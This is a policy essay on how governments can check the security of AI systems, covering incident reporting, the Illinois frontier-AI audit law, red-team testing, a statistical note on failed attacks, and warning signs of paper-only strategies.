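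The plan set no date for the AI centre, so outsiders have no milestone for judging its present state. They can still check whether it has what a working centre needs: members, rules on what they may share, and staff on call at night. The Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws, ordered in June 2026, may have taken over part of the centre's job, since it serves many of the same companies. But a clearinghouse that distributes patches is of limited use against a poisoned dataset or a new form of prompt injection, because neither has a patch.

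Other channels cover parts of the problem:

- The Frontier Model Forum has had an agreement since 2025 under which member companies share information on vulnerabilities and threats. Hospitals, banks and most governments are outside it.
- MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, has since 2024 collected reports of attacks on AI systems and shared them with contributors in anonymous form.
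- The OECD tracks AI incidents through news reports, so it misses whatever the victim kept quiet.
- In the EU, the cybersecurity directive NIS2 requires organisations in important sectors to warn the authorities within 24 hours of a significant incident and to send a fuller notice within 72 hours. An incident that could cause severe disruption or financial loss counts even if it hasn't yet, which makes this a better model for stolen weights than the American laws.

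A small country probably doesn't need a separate AI centre. Its cyber agency can take reports about AI systems through its existing channel, provided the form includes questions about models and training data and someone on staff can understand the answers. Gekker and colleagues also list playbooks for responding to AI incidents among the ten most cost-effective measures. A playbook would set out in advance who may shut down a poisoned model and who must tell the customers.

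### Why companies hold back

A company that reports an attack takes on the risks of reporting, while most of the benefit goes to others, including its competitors. Customers may leave, and their lawyers may use the report as evidence that the company was careless. A detailed account of how the attacker got in also helps future attackers. If the warning came from an intelligence agency, the company may not be free to share it. Many companies also aren't sure whether what happened counts as an incident, which makes it easier to wait than to report.

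Aviation has handled incident reporting better than most industries. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The programme has received well over a million reports, most of them about events in which nobody was hurt. California's and New York's reporting rules for AI leave out most events of that kind.

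Airlines gain little by keeping quiet about what led to a crash, because everyone can see that it happened. A developer that hides a theft of model weights, by contrast, may never have to explain it. Immunity alone would therefore probably produce few reports of thefts. It would work better combined with a duty to report and a penalty for hiding an incident.

Legal protection has also helped companies exchange warnings. A 2015 US law protects them from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share technical signs of cyberattacks in the prescribed way. Congress wrote it with ordinary intrusions in mind, so it may not cover signs of distillation. Congress also let the law lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025 and then revived it only temporarily. A company's lawyers will be slow to approve a sharing agreement if its legal basis may expire within months.

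### Independent audits

Governments receive incident reports after protections have failed, so someone has to check earlier whether the protections work. Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework from January 2028 and hire an outside auditor every year. The law also adopts California's definition of an incident and New York's 72-hour reporting deadline.

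The rules on independence are good. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents, though the developer may require auditors to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The audit under Illinois's frontier AI law is a narrow check on AI security. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) summarises the ten topics that a developer's framework covers. They include the protection of model weights, but poisoned training data isn't listed. The auditor checks whether the developer has a framework and follows it, so a developer that promised modest protection and delivered it would pass. The audit doesn't cover the duty to report incidents, which is in a different section of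 the law. Auditors need access to experts in the safety of frontier models, but the law doesn't require anyone who knows how to break into a network. The developer may also redact anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, which probably includes details of how it protects the weights.

A company can pass a security audit and still be breached. The American retailer Target passed its assessment against the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013, and within three months criminals had stolen about 40 million card numbers from its tills. Illinois's audits could be more useful if the auditor also judged which of RAND's classes of attacker the measures would stop.

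### Hired attackers and state inspectors

The most direct check is to pay skilled people to attack the system. This kind of testing is most developed in banking. Since 2014 the Bank of England has run a programme in which testers copy the methods of real attackers against a bank's live systems. Since January 2025, EU law has required the most important financial firms to take a similar test at least every three years. Regulators identify the firms that must take part and see the results, so a bank can't choose an easy test and then ignore the findings.

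Tests like these can reveal weaknesses that a review of documents could miss. In 2024 CISA published an account of a test in which its specialists broke into a federal agency's systems and stayed for about five months without the agency noticing. A paper audit might well have given the agency credit for having monitoring tools.

A failed attack is weaker evidence than it appears. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest success rate that the results leave reasonably open:

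p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failed | Success rate still reasonably possible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |

If three good testers all fail to reach the weights, that is fairly weak evidence that the weights are secure, and real attackers may be more skilled and have more time. Test results should include how many people tried, for how long and with how much inside help, because a failed attempt by two people over a week is much weaker evidence than one by ten people over six months with inside help.

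Companies that sell attack tests also have an interest in reporting that a client's security has flaws but can be fixed. Government inspectors don't depend on the developer's fees. In the United States, the nuclear regulator stages mock attacks on each commercial power plant at least every three years, and inspectors judge whether the guards could have stopped them. The plants know the dates in advance, so the exercises probably make their security look better than it is, but a government can fix that more easily than it can create an inspection system from scratch.

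The officials who assess AI models also need to be checked. Under the order of June 2026, the director of the NSA both sets the classified standard for "covered frontier models" and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside body is responsible for catching errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while the security agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and staff who already work with the agencies. Because their funding comes from the government rather than developers, they are more independent of the companies than of the officials whose work they would check. The proposal would also suit inspections of how well developers protect their model weights.

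### Counting activities and measuring protection

Ministries tend to report their activities because these are easy to count and the totals never fall. Most of these activities are worth doing, but none of those in the left-hand column below shows that systems have become harder to attack.

| Activity | Measure of protection |
|---|---|
| Guidelines published | Share of inspected systems that meet them |
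| Staff trained | Share of staff who report a planted hostile e-mail |
| Exercises held with developers | Hours before the developer noticed the testers |
| Agreements signed on protecting weights | Class of attacker that failed to reach the weights in a test |
| Reporting channel opened | Days from intrusion to discovery, and from discovery to report |

The number of reported incidents is a poor guide to whether security measures work. It may rise because attacks have increased or because companies have started to trust the reporting office, and a fall is equally ambiguous. Reporting delays are easier to interpret. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports an auditor's finding about Services Australia, the agency that had to wait for OpenAI's email. Of the 165 data breaches the agency reported to the privacy regulator over seven years, 117 took 50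 days or more to get there. These were ordinary breaches of personal data, but the figure shows that a legal duty to report does not by itself produce prompt reports.

The British government promised to harden its critical functions significantly against cyberattack by 2025. Independent assessors examined 58 critical government systems and found serious weaknesses in basic controls. The National Audit Office, which checks public spending for parliament, published the findings in January 2025 and concluded that the government would miss its target. The check worked because it had a deadline, a defined set of systems and assessors who didn't run those systems. A ministry could check its AI systems the same way and publish only the totals, so attackers would learn nothing about any particular system.

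Looking for a published budget is the weakest of these checks but the easiest. It shows whether anyone has the money to act. The budget line has to be specific to the security of AI systems, because a sum for "AI and cybersecurity" could go entirely to network defence tools. It is also worth checking a year later how much of the money the ministry spent, and on what.

### Signs that the goal exists only on paper

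A short passage is a reason to look more closely at a strategy, but it doesn't prove that the strategy is weak. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026), in *Australia’s official plan for AI safety*, complain that the country's plan for AI safety is little more than a single dot point. A single line that names who is responsible and sets a date would be better than a chapter that does neither. The signs below are stronger evidence of weakness.

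| Sign | Example |
|---|---|
| The government has promised only to consider acting | Australia's recommendation on incident reporting |
| A rule leaves out the event it seems to be for | SB 53, when someone steals weights and nobody is hurt |
| The promise has no date, so it can never be late | The US information-sharing centre for AI |
| The deadline applies to work that outsiders can't see | The American baseline practices due on 3 October 2026 |
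| Nobody in particular is responsible | Canada's promise of "secure digital systems" |
| The office that sets the standard also decides who meets it | The NSA's test for covered frontier models |
| The target depends on a check that nobody has defined | Kenya's 100 per cent pass rate on cybersecurity audits |

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. A test may be secret for good reasons, and a government that has only promised to consider a law may later pass one. If several signs appear in the same item, an evaluator should ask the ministry when an outsider last tried to get past the protection, and what happened. Officials with a working policy can usually answer, even if they have to leave out details.
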